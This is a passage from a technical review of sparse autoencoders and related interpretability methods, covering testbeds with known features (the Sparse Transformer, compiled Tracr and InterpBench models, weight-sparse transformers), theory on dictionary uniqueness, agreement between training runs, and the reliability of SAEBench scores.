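Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP consists of neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, the input pattern it responds to, and a value $v_i$, the vector it adds to the output when it is active. An ordinary MLP can have a large share of its neurons active at once. The Sparse Transformer has a TopK gate that keeps only the eight most active neurons on each token and sets the rest to zero. The output is then

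$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \max(0,\, k_i^\top x), \qquad |S(x)| \le 8,$$

where $x$ is the MLP's input and $S(x)$ is the set of neurons that pass the gate.

This has the form SAEs assume, without noise. The value vectors are the true dictionary, and the neurons' activations are the true code. Anyone can read the dictionary from the weights and the code from a single run of the model.

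The main model has five layers, 256-dimensional activations and 8,192 neurons in each MLP. The average neuron fires on about one token in 1,024. Korznikov and colleagues trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Training on these ordinary English sentences determined the feature directions and how often features fire together, whereas researchers chose both in SynthSAEBench.

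The known sum covers only the MLP's output. The residual stream, on which researchers often train SAEs, also contains token embeddings and the outputs of attention heads, which have no known units.

The gate reduces predictive accuracy somewhat, but a wider MLP can make up for it. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities and fitted a power law to their losses. According to the fit, reducing the active neurons from 64 to eight requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to reach the same loss. Very wide and sparse models leave more neurons unused, though. In the most extreme one, 23% of the neurons practically never fired, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

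### What the neurons respond to

Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 of the neurons to test whether they are interpretable. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to pick out which of 20 new excerpts activated it. Half of the excerpts did, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 0.866 |
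| Ordinary model with the same loss | 0.605 |
| Ordinary model with the same width | 0.667 |

The Sparse Transformer scores 3.5 times as far above chance as the ordinary model with the same loss, and width alone explains little of the difference.

The neurons also affect the model's predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. With only 11 neurons left on, it kept about 95% of that probability. Switching off those 11 reduced the probability to a fifth, whereas switching off 11 random neurons hardly changed it. For 15 of 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the probability, and the median was 12.

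This is good evidence that the typical neuron has a describable main role, but not that each neuron stands for a single concept. The test excerpts favoured strong activations, and the published examples show that weak activations can occur on different kinds of text. One neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash in phrases such as "they saw something beautiful – a rainbow". It also fires, at about a tenth of its peak, on "it" in "Lily didn't like it".

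Neurons in ordinary language models show the same pattern. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of learned latents, but that the neurons were harder to interpret when the sample covered their full range of activations. So although we know exactly which neurons fire in the Sparse Transformer and what vectors they add, we still have to test what they mean.

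### Recovering the value vectors

Korznikov and colleagues used the model to compare SAEs with transcoders. An SAE receives the MLP's output $y$ and reconstructs it. A transcoder has the same architecture but receives the MLP's input $x$ and predicts $y$, so it has to learn what the layer computes. They trained both on the middle layer with 8,192 latents, one per neuron. The score is MMCS against the true value vectors. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the reconstruction error as a share of the signal:

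| Type of sparsity | MMCS, transcoder | MMCS, SAE | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 | 3.6% | 5.3% |

In their main comparison, the transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, which they describe as an improvement of 52.6%. That percentage doesn't account for chance. By the earlier formula, 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.27. The transcoder is 0.44 above this level and the SAE 0.20, so the transcoder's margin over chance is more than twice the SAE's. Random atoms with the same uneven spread as the real outputs might score higher than 0.27.

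Even the transcoder is far from complete recovery, since a cosine of 0.709 is an angle of 45 degrees. The average could mean that every neuron was partly recovered, or that 60% were recovered perfectly and 40% only at chance level. It also gives every neuron equal weight, although firing rates range from 0.01% to 0.45% of tokens in just a few published examples. An SAE could reconstruct well by learning the frequent neurons and missing the rare ones. The model's true code is available, so F1 scores and a breakdown by firing rate would be easy to add.

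The differences between training runs were tiny, around 0.0001, but those runs varied only the SAEs and transcoders, and all used the same layer of the same language model. Korznikov and colleagues trained all 35 language models from the same random seed, so the results don't show how much recovery would vary between language models.

The SAE does badly even though the data match its assumptions exactly. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this is because it can reconstruct the output with convenient directions that have nothing to do with the computation, while the transcoder has to reproduce the layer's behaviour. They point out that the SAE could have learned the true value vectors as its dictionary.

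However, the SAE's encoder may not be able to use that dictionary. Suppose eight neurons are active with strength 1, and all value vectors have unit length and random directions. The output's projection onto an inactive neuron's value vector then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8/256}$, or 0.18, and the largest of more than 8,000 such projections is around 0.7. If one of the eight neurons had a strength of only 0.5, an encoder that used these projections would usually select an inactive neuron instead. A transcoder avoids this problem because its input is $x$, from which the true keys identify the active neurons exactly.

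Korznikov and colleagues reply to a related objection, that the transcoder outperforms the SAE because it has the same form as the MLP. The transcoder also does better with 4 or 16 active latents, with BatchTopK and with the Matryoshka loss, and in these variants its form no longer matches the MLP's exactly. But a transcoder latent can still detect a neuron by using that neuron's true key, which an SAE latent cannot do. Researchers could separate the two explanations by fixing the SAE's atoms to the true value vectors and training only the encoder. If the error were higher than with learned atoms, the encoder would be at least partly responsible.

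Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest another reason for caution. They examined 13 public transcoders for ordinary language models and looked for latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, such latents accounted for about half of all latent activations, and more than half in Google's Gemma 3 models. Transcoders tend to copy neurons even where the neurons mix several concepts. Copying helps them on a test that uses neurons as the reference, whether or not each neuron is a meaningful feature.

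Transcoders also learn features that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none. In the Sparse Transformer, such a latent would not raise the MMCS score.

### The Matryoshka variant

The Matryoshka SAE, the only structured design in the comparison, had the lowest recovery. Its score of 0.365 was 0.10 above chance, half the margin of the flat TopK SAE. The Matryoshka loss also lowered the transcoder's score from 0.709 to 0.559. But Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 scores on SynthSAEBench.

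One explanation is that the neurons don't form a hierarchy. A few early latents must then represent thousands of unrelated neurons, so one atom can blend several value vectors. Matryoshka SAEs also fail almost completely on independent synthetic features, which fits this explanation.

It is also possible that the Sparse Transformer has a hierarchy of concepts that its neurons have absorbed. The gate favors absorption much as TopK does in an SAE, because a single "elephant" neuron that also writes the "animal" part uses one of the eight places instead of two. If the neurons absorb concepts this way, a flat TopK dictionary with the same fault would match the reference better than a Matryoshka dictionary that separated the two concepts.

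Researchers could check for absorption among the neurons directly by looking for a general neuron that stays off where a more specific one fires, even though their value vectors overlap. Without that check, the Matryoshka result shows only that this prior makes these neurons harder to recover, not that the prior is wrong for language.

The other structured priors have been tested even less. A researcher can measure from the true code which neurons fire together, so a correlated prior could use the real correlations instead of estimates from a flat SAE. Korznikov and colleagues report some strong correlations, including pairs of neurons with a pointwise mutual information above 5, which means they fire together more than 32 times as often as they would by chance.

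The model's activations may have less structure that a temporal prior can use. Many of the published neurons respond to one position in a phrase, such as "Today" at the start of a sentence or the comma after a character's speech. The gate also allows no more active neurons late in a story than early on. Each neuron contributes a single direction, and nothing in the design makes several neurons act as a group.

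### Compressing the known units

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the middle layer's 8,192 neurons. It reproduced the outputs with an error of 7.8%. To see how the dense MLP represented the original neurons, they measured each dense neuron's average activity when a given original neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. For each dense neuron, about 150 original neurons accounted for 80%. One dense neuron combined original neurons for body parts and for expressions of time with two other unrelated ones.

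A dense neuron's value vector had an average cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the weighted average of the original value vectors assigned to it, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. The dense layer is itself a promising testbed, so a researcher could train a dictionary on its 1,024 neurons and check the latents against the firing of the original neurons, using real sentences and genuine superposition. The match would be imperfect because of the 7.8% error, and because the original neurons may not correspond to single directions in the dense layer.

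Original neurons that fire together were also spread over more similar sets of dense neurons. Korznikov and colleagues compare this to absorption, but part of the similarity follows from how they measure it. If two original neurons always fired on the same tokens, the dense neurons' average activity on those tokens would be the same for both, however the dense layer represented them.

### Programs compiled into transformers

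Researchers can also write a program first and then build a transformer that runs it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented *Tracr*, a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights. Each variable in the program gets its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of all other variables.

One example model computes the fraction of tokens so far that were "x". Its residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (including one for each possible token), one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the running fraction. This design fixes relations that a structured prior should recover. The token directions form a group in which only one is active at a time, and "the current token is x" depends entirely on the token direction for "x".

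A compiled model has no superposition, which makes some tests too easy. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score for an SAE-based method on four compiled programs. To create superposition, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Their example program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. In an eight-dimensional version, the directions for the token "x" and for "the current token is x" partly overlapped. Lindner and colleagues suggested that dictionary learning might reverse the compression.

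The compression can also change the program. A compressed sorting program still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its activations and the intended ones was only about 0.8. The original used a separate direction for each target position, while the compressed version apparently stored the position as the size of a single number. A benchmark that still used a group of directions as the correct answer would then give a lower score to a dictionary that correctly described the compressed model.

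Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made compiled programs more realistic by training new transformers to follow them. Their method relies on swaps:

1. Run the transformer on one input, but replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its activation on a second input.
2. Make the same swap in the program, and train the transformer to give the output that the program then gives.
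3. Swap components that have no role in the program, and train the transformer to leave its output unchanged.

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers trained in this way. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until they passed both kinds of swap every time on validation data. In one example, the trained model's weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer, whereas most of the compiled model's weights were zero. Researchers have used InterpBench to compare methods that search for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. One method, ACDC, clearly beat another that had seemed about as good in earlier comparisons.

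The reference units are too coarse for dictionary learning. Training fixes which attention head or MLP carries a variable, but not whether that component represents the variable along a single direction, or which direction it uses. Each model also performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because the models have too few features for the results to mean much. They proposed training on directions instead of whole components, and putting many circuits into one model.

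Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso took up the second proposal in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024). They trained several circuits through a shared MLP, hoping that its neurons would serve more than one task and give SAEs something to separate. They did not get as far as checking whether this had happened.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) extends InterpBench by using the source programs to label the roles of 163 components in 84 circuits. The resulting benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, tests whether AI agents can work out what a component does. The best agent chose the right one of five roles for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The labels make InterpBench more useful for testing explanations, but they still apply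 to whole components.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The Sparse Transformer limits how many neurons are active. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the number of connections instead. In their sparsest models, trained on Python code, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few input and output connections. On a set of simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss.

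One circuit determines which quotation mark closes a string. It uses a neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and a second neuron that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Another circuit stores the nesting depth of lists as the strength of one activation.

Both examples would complicate a recovery test. SAE latents cannot be negative, so an SAE would need two latents for the neuron that distinguishes the marks. A score that matches each neuron to one latent would count only one of them. A yes-or-no label would miss most of what the nesting-depth unit represents. Activations are also much less sparse than in the Sparse Transformer, with about one in four nonzero at each point where Gao and colleagues applied the limit. Weight-sparse models are therefore better suited to checking how units connect than to testing a method that assumes only a few active features.

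The units in weight-sparse models are not all single concepts either. Gao and colleagues found that some parts of a circuit had the same meaning across the whole training distribution and others did not. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a rule for when a given weight should matter. They then switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied and measured how much of the original performance returned. They also checked the reverse case, so that a rule could not pass by covering too much text. On new text, rules worked reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models therefore failed the test, though a weight could still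 be meaningful without having a short rule.

All of these approaches are limited by model size. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the Sparse Transformer's concepts are largely those found in children's stories. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, suggest using the neurons of ordinary language models instead. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement. This makes neurons useful reference points in larger models, but without a gate their output is not an exact sum of a few vectors.

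Gao and colleagues tried to link the two kinds of model by training a weight-sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. Each bridge works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. When they changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

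## Agreement between independently trained dictionaries

Models with known internal units are small and built for the purpose. For ordinary language models, some researchers hope to determine the features from the activations alone. If only one dictionary can express a set of activations sparsely, every successful training run should find it. Researchers could then establish features without labels by checking whether separate runs agree.

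In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give an ambitious version of this argument. Under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify its inputs represents the variables behind the data up to a linear map, and sparse coding can then undo that map. The assumptions include that hidden variables generated the data, that all of them matter for the task, and that training reached the global optimum. They call the first assumption somewhat controversial.

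### A uniqueness theorem

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from earlier work on dictionary learning. It has three conditions:

1. Every activation is exactly a sum of at most $k$ atoms.
2. Two different codes with at most $k$ active latents never give the same activation. This is the spark condition, and it holds when any $2k$ atoms are linearly independent.
3. The data contain enough different combinations of active features, at enough different strengths.

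If another dictionary of the same width satisfies the spark condition and reconstructs these data exactly with at most $k$ active latents, it has the same atoms up to order and scale.

The number of activations in the theorem is $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ for $m$ atoms with $k$ active. In Song and colleagues' toy problem, with 16 atoms and three active, this is 940,800. They trained on 50,000 activations and still recovered the atoms almost perfectly, which shows that far fewer can be enough. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active, the formula gives about $10^{363}$.

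All three conditions are doubtful for language models. SAEs commonly leave 10% to 30% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows the right width or $k$. Nested features violate the third condition because the child never occurs alone, which is why two dictionaries could express the cat and elephant activations exactly. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails if three features lie in one plane and two can be active at once.

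### What a one-step encoder misses

The theorem describes exact solutions and does not show that training finds one. Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs come close to meeting its conditions because training encourages the encoder to recover $z$ from $Dz$. But a one-step TopK encoder cannot do this for all sparse codes when there are more atoms than dimensions ($m > d$). On the active latents, its output is $W_{\text{enc}}Dz$ plus a constant. For the encoder to return every code with two or more active latents, each active latent's output must equal its own strength regardless of the others, so $W_{\text{enc}}D$ must be the identity matrix. This is impossible because the identity matrix has rank $m$, while $W_{\text{enc}}D$ has rank at most $d$.

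The sparse code an SAE computes falls short of the best one. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination of features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features. Classical sparse coding can work with a roughly linear width.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. Their encoder uses the true directions:

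| Code | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sparsest exact code | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| One-step encoder | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row, which is not in their paper, separates two problems. The three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged, and even a perfect sparse coder would return the smaller code. The encoder causes only the further loss, including the disappearance of feature 2.

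Cui and colleagues also prove that an SAE recovers features uniquely when the features are so sparse that two almost never occur together. The proof assumes that no two feature directions have a positive cosine similarity. At most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy this, but SAEs often have 20 times as many latents as dimensions.

### The theory of atomic features

The classical theorem requires a dictionary of the right size, which nobody can guarantee. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) study what happens when the dictionary is too small. They assume that each activation is an exact sparse sum of at most $K$ "atomic" features, and that no small set of atoms is close to linearly dependent.

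Their main result is the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and number the features from most to least common. Let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares beyond the $m$-th feature. A dictionary with $m$ atoms then recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or on the total number of features. A dictionary holding the $m$ most common atoms makes errors only when a rarer feature is active, so its error is at most of order $T(m)$. Any dictionary with a comparable error cannot be badly wrong about a feature that occurs much more often than all of those rarer ones together.

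The guarantee covers few features. If $p_i$ falls as $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is about $1/m$ on the same scale, and even with $C = 1$ the guarantee for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms covers only the 128 most common features. If $p_i$ falls as $1/i$, roughly as word frequencies do, the guarantee covers only one feature when the dictionary has half as many atoms as there are features. Peng and colleagues call their bound weak, and their simulated SAEs recovered a much larger share. The theorem also assumes that the sparsity is correct, that the codes are near-optimal, and that any feature is sometimes present without any given other feature.

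That last assumption rules out hierarchies, so they prove a second version for families with one parent and two children, exactly one of which is active whenever the parent is. It guarantees recovery of when each feature fires, but not of its direction. For parent $i$ and child $j$ with atoms $a_i$ and $a_j$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

for any $\lambda \ge 0$. The right-hand side uses a different child atom, yet both latents fire on the same inputs as before. Absorption is impossible here because the strengths of parent and child vary freely, whereas in the elephant example they were fixed.

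Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two text-embedding models, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Google's gemini-embedding-2. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common features persist as dictionaries grow | Atoms of a 4,096-latent SAE with a match in all five larger SAEs | 73% and 69% for the two models |
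| Different data give overlapping dictionaries | Shared atoms between SAEs trained on five collections of text | 26% to 59% |
| Large SAEs recover both parents and children | Best F1 for spelling prefixes, places and species | highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents |

Two atoms counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, far above chance at this size. The persistence result is the most informative, because the old atoms should disappear if wider SAEs only split features more finely.

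The third prediction includes the surprising claim that a parent latent that splits in a medium-sized SAE should return in a larger one. A latent for words starting with "a" did this, covering 96% of words starting with "ab" in an SAE with 512 latents, 24% with 2,048 and 95% with 131,072. However, the largest SAEs also had four times as many active latents as the smallest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared, so it may be mostly an effect of too tight a sparsity limit.

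Each embedding represents a whole text, so these results may not carry over to the token-by-token activations inside a language model. Peng and colleagues say that testing on such activations is the natural next step.

### Optimal dictionaries for data that break the assumptions

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, makes no assumption that sparse features generated the data. The paper derives conditions that any local optimum of the L1 loss must satisfy, assuming the best possible code for every activation. For two latents $i$ and $j$ whose atoms have cosine $c$, and where $j$ is sometimes off, one condition is that $-c$ lies within the range of

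$$\frac{z_j}{\text{mean of } z_j} - 1$$

over the tokens on which latent $i$ is off. If "labrador" fires only where "dog" does, then $z_j$ is zero on all of those tokens and the range is the single value −1. The condition then requires $c = 1$, meaning identical atoms. An optimal L1 dictionary therefore never contains a latent that fires strictly within another, whatever the language model does. Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition, because they turn the hierarchy into categories that exclude one another.

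Dorrell tested an L1 SAE on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. The test is easier to pass than that count makes it seem. A latent that fires at strength 1 on 1% of tokens has a mean of 0.01, so if the pair's atoms are perpendicular, it needs only one token on which it reaches 0.01 and the other latent doesn't fire. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed code or French and German text, so an SAE can fail the test.

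Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries seems to conflict with the atomic theory. As in the elephant example, one joint atom has a lower L1 penalty than two separate ones. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary can therefore give every data point its own atom, so features keep splitting. Peng and colleagues avoid this by fixing $K$, studying dictionaries smaller than the true one, and excluding dictionaries with nearly dependent atoms. Ordinary SAE training does not impose this last restriction, so either account could describe a very wide SAE.

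### How far separate runs agree

The most direct test is to train the same SAE twice from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They found the best one-to-one matching between the two SAEs' encoders, and another between their decoders. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired the same two latents, with cosine similarities above 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

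Wider SAEs and SAEs with more active latents agreed less, and longer training raised agreement. The rarest latents were the least likely to have a counterpart, as the recovery principle would suggest, but many unmatched latents fired more often than latents present in all nine SAEs. Some unmatched latents were also easy to interpret, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

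Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each atom they measured the share of other runs containing an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7. They called it stable if at least 95% of runs had one and unstable if at most 5% did. The average share was about 75%. They also compared types of SAE, all with 16,384 latents:

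| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations at several sparsity levels. BatchTopK scored almost the same as TopK. About 8% of the TopK SAE's atoms were still unstable after training on up to 10 billion tokens.

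Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off random sets of unstable latents affected reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than switching off random sets of stable ones, even though they switched off four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower firing rate. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones.

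The unstable atoms still had structure, however. They occupied an effective 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable atoms, and their main directions in one run also described the unstable atoms in other runs well. The unstable set is only about a fifth as large as the stable one, which by itself lowers its effective dimension somewhat. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of any set of directions on average, so the overlap between runs is weak evidence unless it is well above that.

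A synthetic test shows how such a pattern can arise. In 32 dimensions, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general positions and another 20 in a single plane, with eight active at a time. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while atoms for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The 20 features break the spark condition, so the uniqueness theorem does not imply that runs will agree on them. This may explain GPT-2's unstable atoms, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains all of them.

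### The case for consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues want researchers to report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction error, and they propose measuring it with the MCC between two learned dictionaries. If a new run gives new latents, other groups cannot easily replicate findings about the old ones, and researchers have to start interpreting latents again. Steering and unlearning also rely on the chosen latent not being an accident of the seed.

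On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached an agreement of 0.80. Agreement rose with firing rate, from 0.51 for the 127 rarest latents to 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. A language model also rated explanations of closely matched latents as much more alike than those of poorly matched ones. Song and colleagues chose the settings for each type of SAE based on agreement across three runs, so 0.80 is an achievable level rather than a typical one.

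This study found more agreement between TopK SAEs than between L1 SAEs, which contradicts the other two studies. This may be because its score averages over all latents, and its L1 SAE had many that rarely fired and matched poorly. The studies also used different settings and layers, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

### Shared errors

Agreement could replace ground truth only if it tracked recovery. Suppose two runs each learn an atom that has cosine $r$ with the true feature, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between their errors, the parts of the atoms perpendicular to that feature. The cosine between the two atoms is then

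$$r^2 + (1 - r^2)\,\rho.$$

A cosine of 0.70 between runs implies a cosine of 0.84 with the truth if the runs' errors are unrelated. But runs with identical errors have a cosine of 1 with each other, whatever their cosine $r$ with the truth.

In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, with 80 latents for 800 features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60, close to the $0.75^2$ expected if the runs' errors are mostly unrelated. With 160 latents for 80 features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77, since runs with spare latents can learn different atoms for the same feature. Song and colleagues conclude that agreement is a practical lower bound on recovery. By the formula, the bound holds only when $\rho$ is at most $r/(1+r)$, or 0.43 at a recovery of 0.75. Absorption can make agreement exceed recovery, because every run can learn the same joint atom for "animal" and "elephant",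 which has a cosine of only 0.71 with each feature.

A stronger prior raises agreement between seeds, whether or not the prior is true, because it leaves fewer equally good solutions. Principal component analysis is an extreme case. It returns the same directions on every run, yet in the earlier example with two correlated features those directions had a cosine of 0.71 with the true ones. This agreement also depends on using the same data. When Peng and colleagues ran principal component analysis on different collections of text, the median share of matching directions was 1%.

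The high stability of L1 and HierarchicalTopK SAEs is therefore weak evidence that their atoms are the model's features, especially as both reconstruct activations worse than TopK SAEs do. A shared seed can also create agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may explain why another group had matched latents so well between adjacent layers.

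Comparing runs with different priors is more informative. Suppose flat SAEs have a recovery of 0.8 with unrelated errors, so they agree with each other at 0.64. A structured prior that fits the model might raise recovery to 0.9, while a false one might lower it to 0.7 but make the errors more alike:

| Structured prior | Recovery | Error cosine, $\rho$ | Agreement with itself | Agreement with flat SAEs |
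|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Does not fit | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Agreement between runs with the same prior can't distinguish the two cases. But a structured SAE whose prior fits the activations will agree with flat SAEs more than they agree with each other, as long as its errors are unrelated to theirs. Lower agreement doesn't show that the prior is wrong. If all flat SAEs absorb "animal" into "elephant", a Matryoshka SAE that separates the two features will agree with the flat SAEs less because it avoids their shared error. Gerasimov and colleagues and Song and colleagues measured agreement only within each type of SAE, but they could make this comparison with dictionaries they have already trained.

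Agreement across dictionary sizes helps to rule out hedging, because a hedged atom changes as the dictionary grows. It does not rule out errors that improve the training objective at every size.

Dictionaries trained on different language models overlap even less. Peng and colleagues matched latents between their two embedding models by how similarly they fired on the same texts. About 11,000 of 131,072 latents had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, including latents for trade tariffs and mechanical bearings. Such a match is evidence that a latent is not a quirk of one model, but both latents might simply respond to the same words. Comparing them with word counts would help test this.

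As another control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable atoms fell sharply, although automatic explanations of the latents could still score well. The stability in the trained model therefore depends on what GPT-2 learned, even if the atoms are not the model's features.

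## SAEBench and the reliability of scores without true features

Researchers usually compare a new SAE design for ordinary language models with older ones on proxy metrics. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected eight of these metrics into what is now the standard test suite and used it to compare more than 200 SAEs. If these metrics tracked recovery of the true features, they would be an easy way to test a structured prior on real activations.

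### The eight scores

- Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. It is 1 if the model's loss doesn't change, and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than setting the activation to zero.
- Automated interpretation is the test used on the Sparse Transformer's neurons, which measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where it fires.
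- For sparse probing, a linear classifier has to predict a labelled concept, such as a person's profession, from only one, two or five latents.
- The absorption score extends the first-letter test described earlier to cover partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once.
- RAVEL tests edits to facts. Researchers copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the cause score) while still saying that its people speak French (the isolation score). The overall score is the average of the two.
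- The unlearning score measures whether suppressing certain latents removes knowledge of hazardous biology and leaves other knowledge intact.
- For spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a classifier for profession on data where profession and gender always coincide. They then set the latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much of the resulting bias disappears.
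- For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they train one classifier per profession, set the latents most relevant to one profession to zero, and measure how much more that classifier suffers than the others.

Only one of the seven SAE types compared, the Matryoshka SAE, was a structured design. At typical sparsity it had the best scores on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than the others. Its lead grew with dictionary size, as expected if it mainly helps by preventing absorption, which gets worse in wide flat SAEs.

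### Noise between runs of the same test

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin, one of the researchers behind SAEBench, later audited five of its eight scores. He also audited sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that tunes each classifier by cross-validation and replaces the original five datasets with the 113 used in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). He left out absorption, the score that Matryoshka SAEs were most directly designed to improve, because it diagnoses one specific failure.

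For the first test, Chanin scored one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times with different random seeds. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread is noise in the test. If a score has standard deviation $s$ between runs, the difference between two single runs has standard deviation $s\sqrt2$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, the 95% threshold uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

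$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt2\, s \approx 3.93\, s.$$

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
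| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
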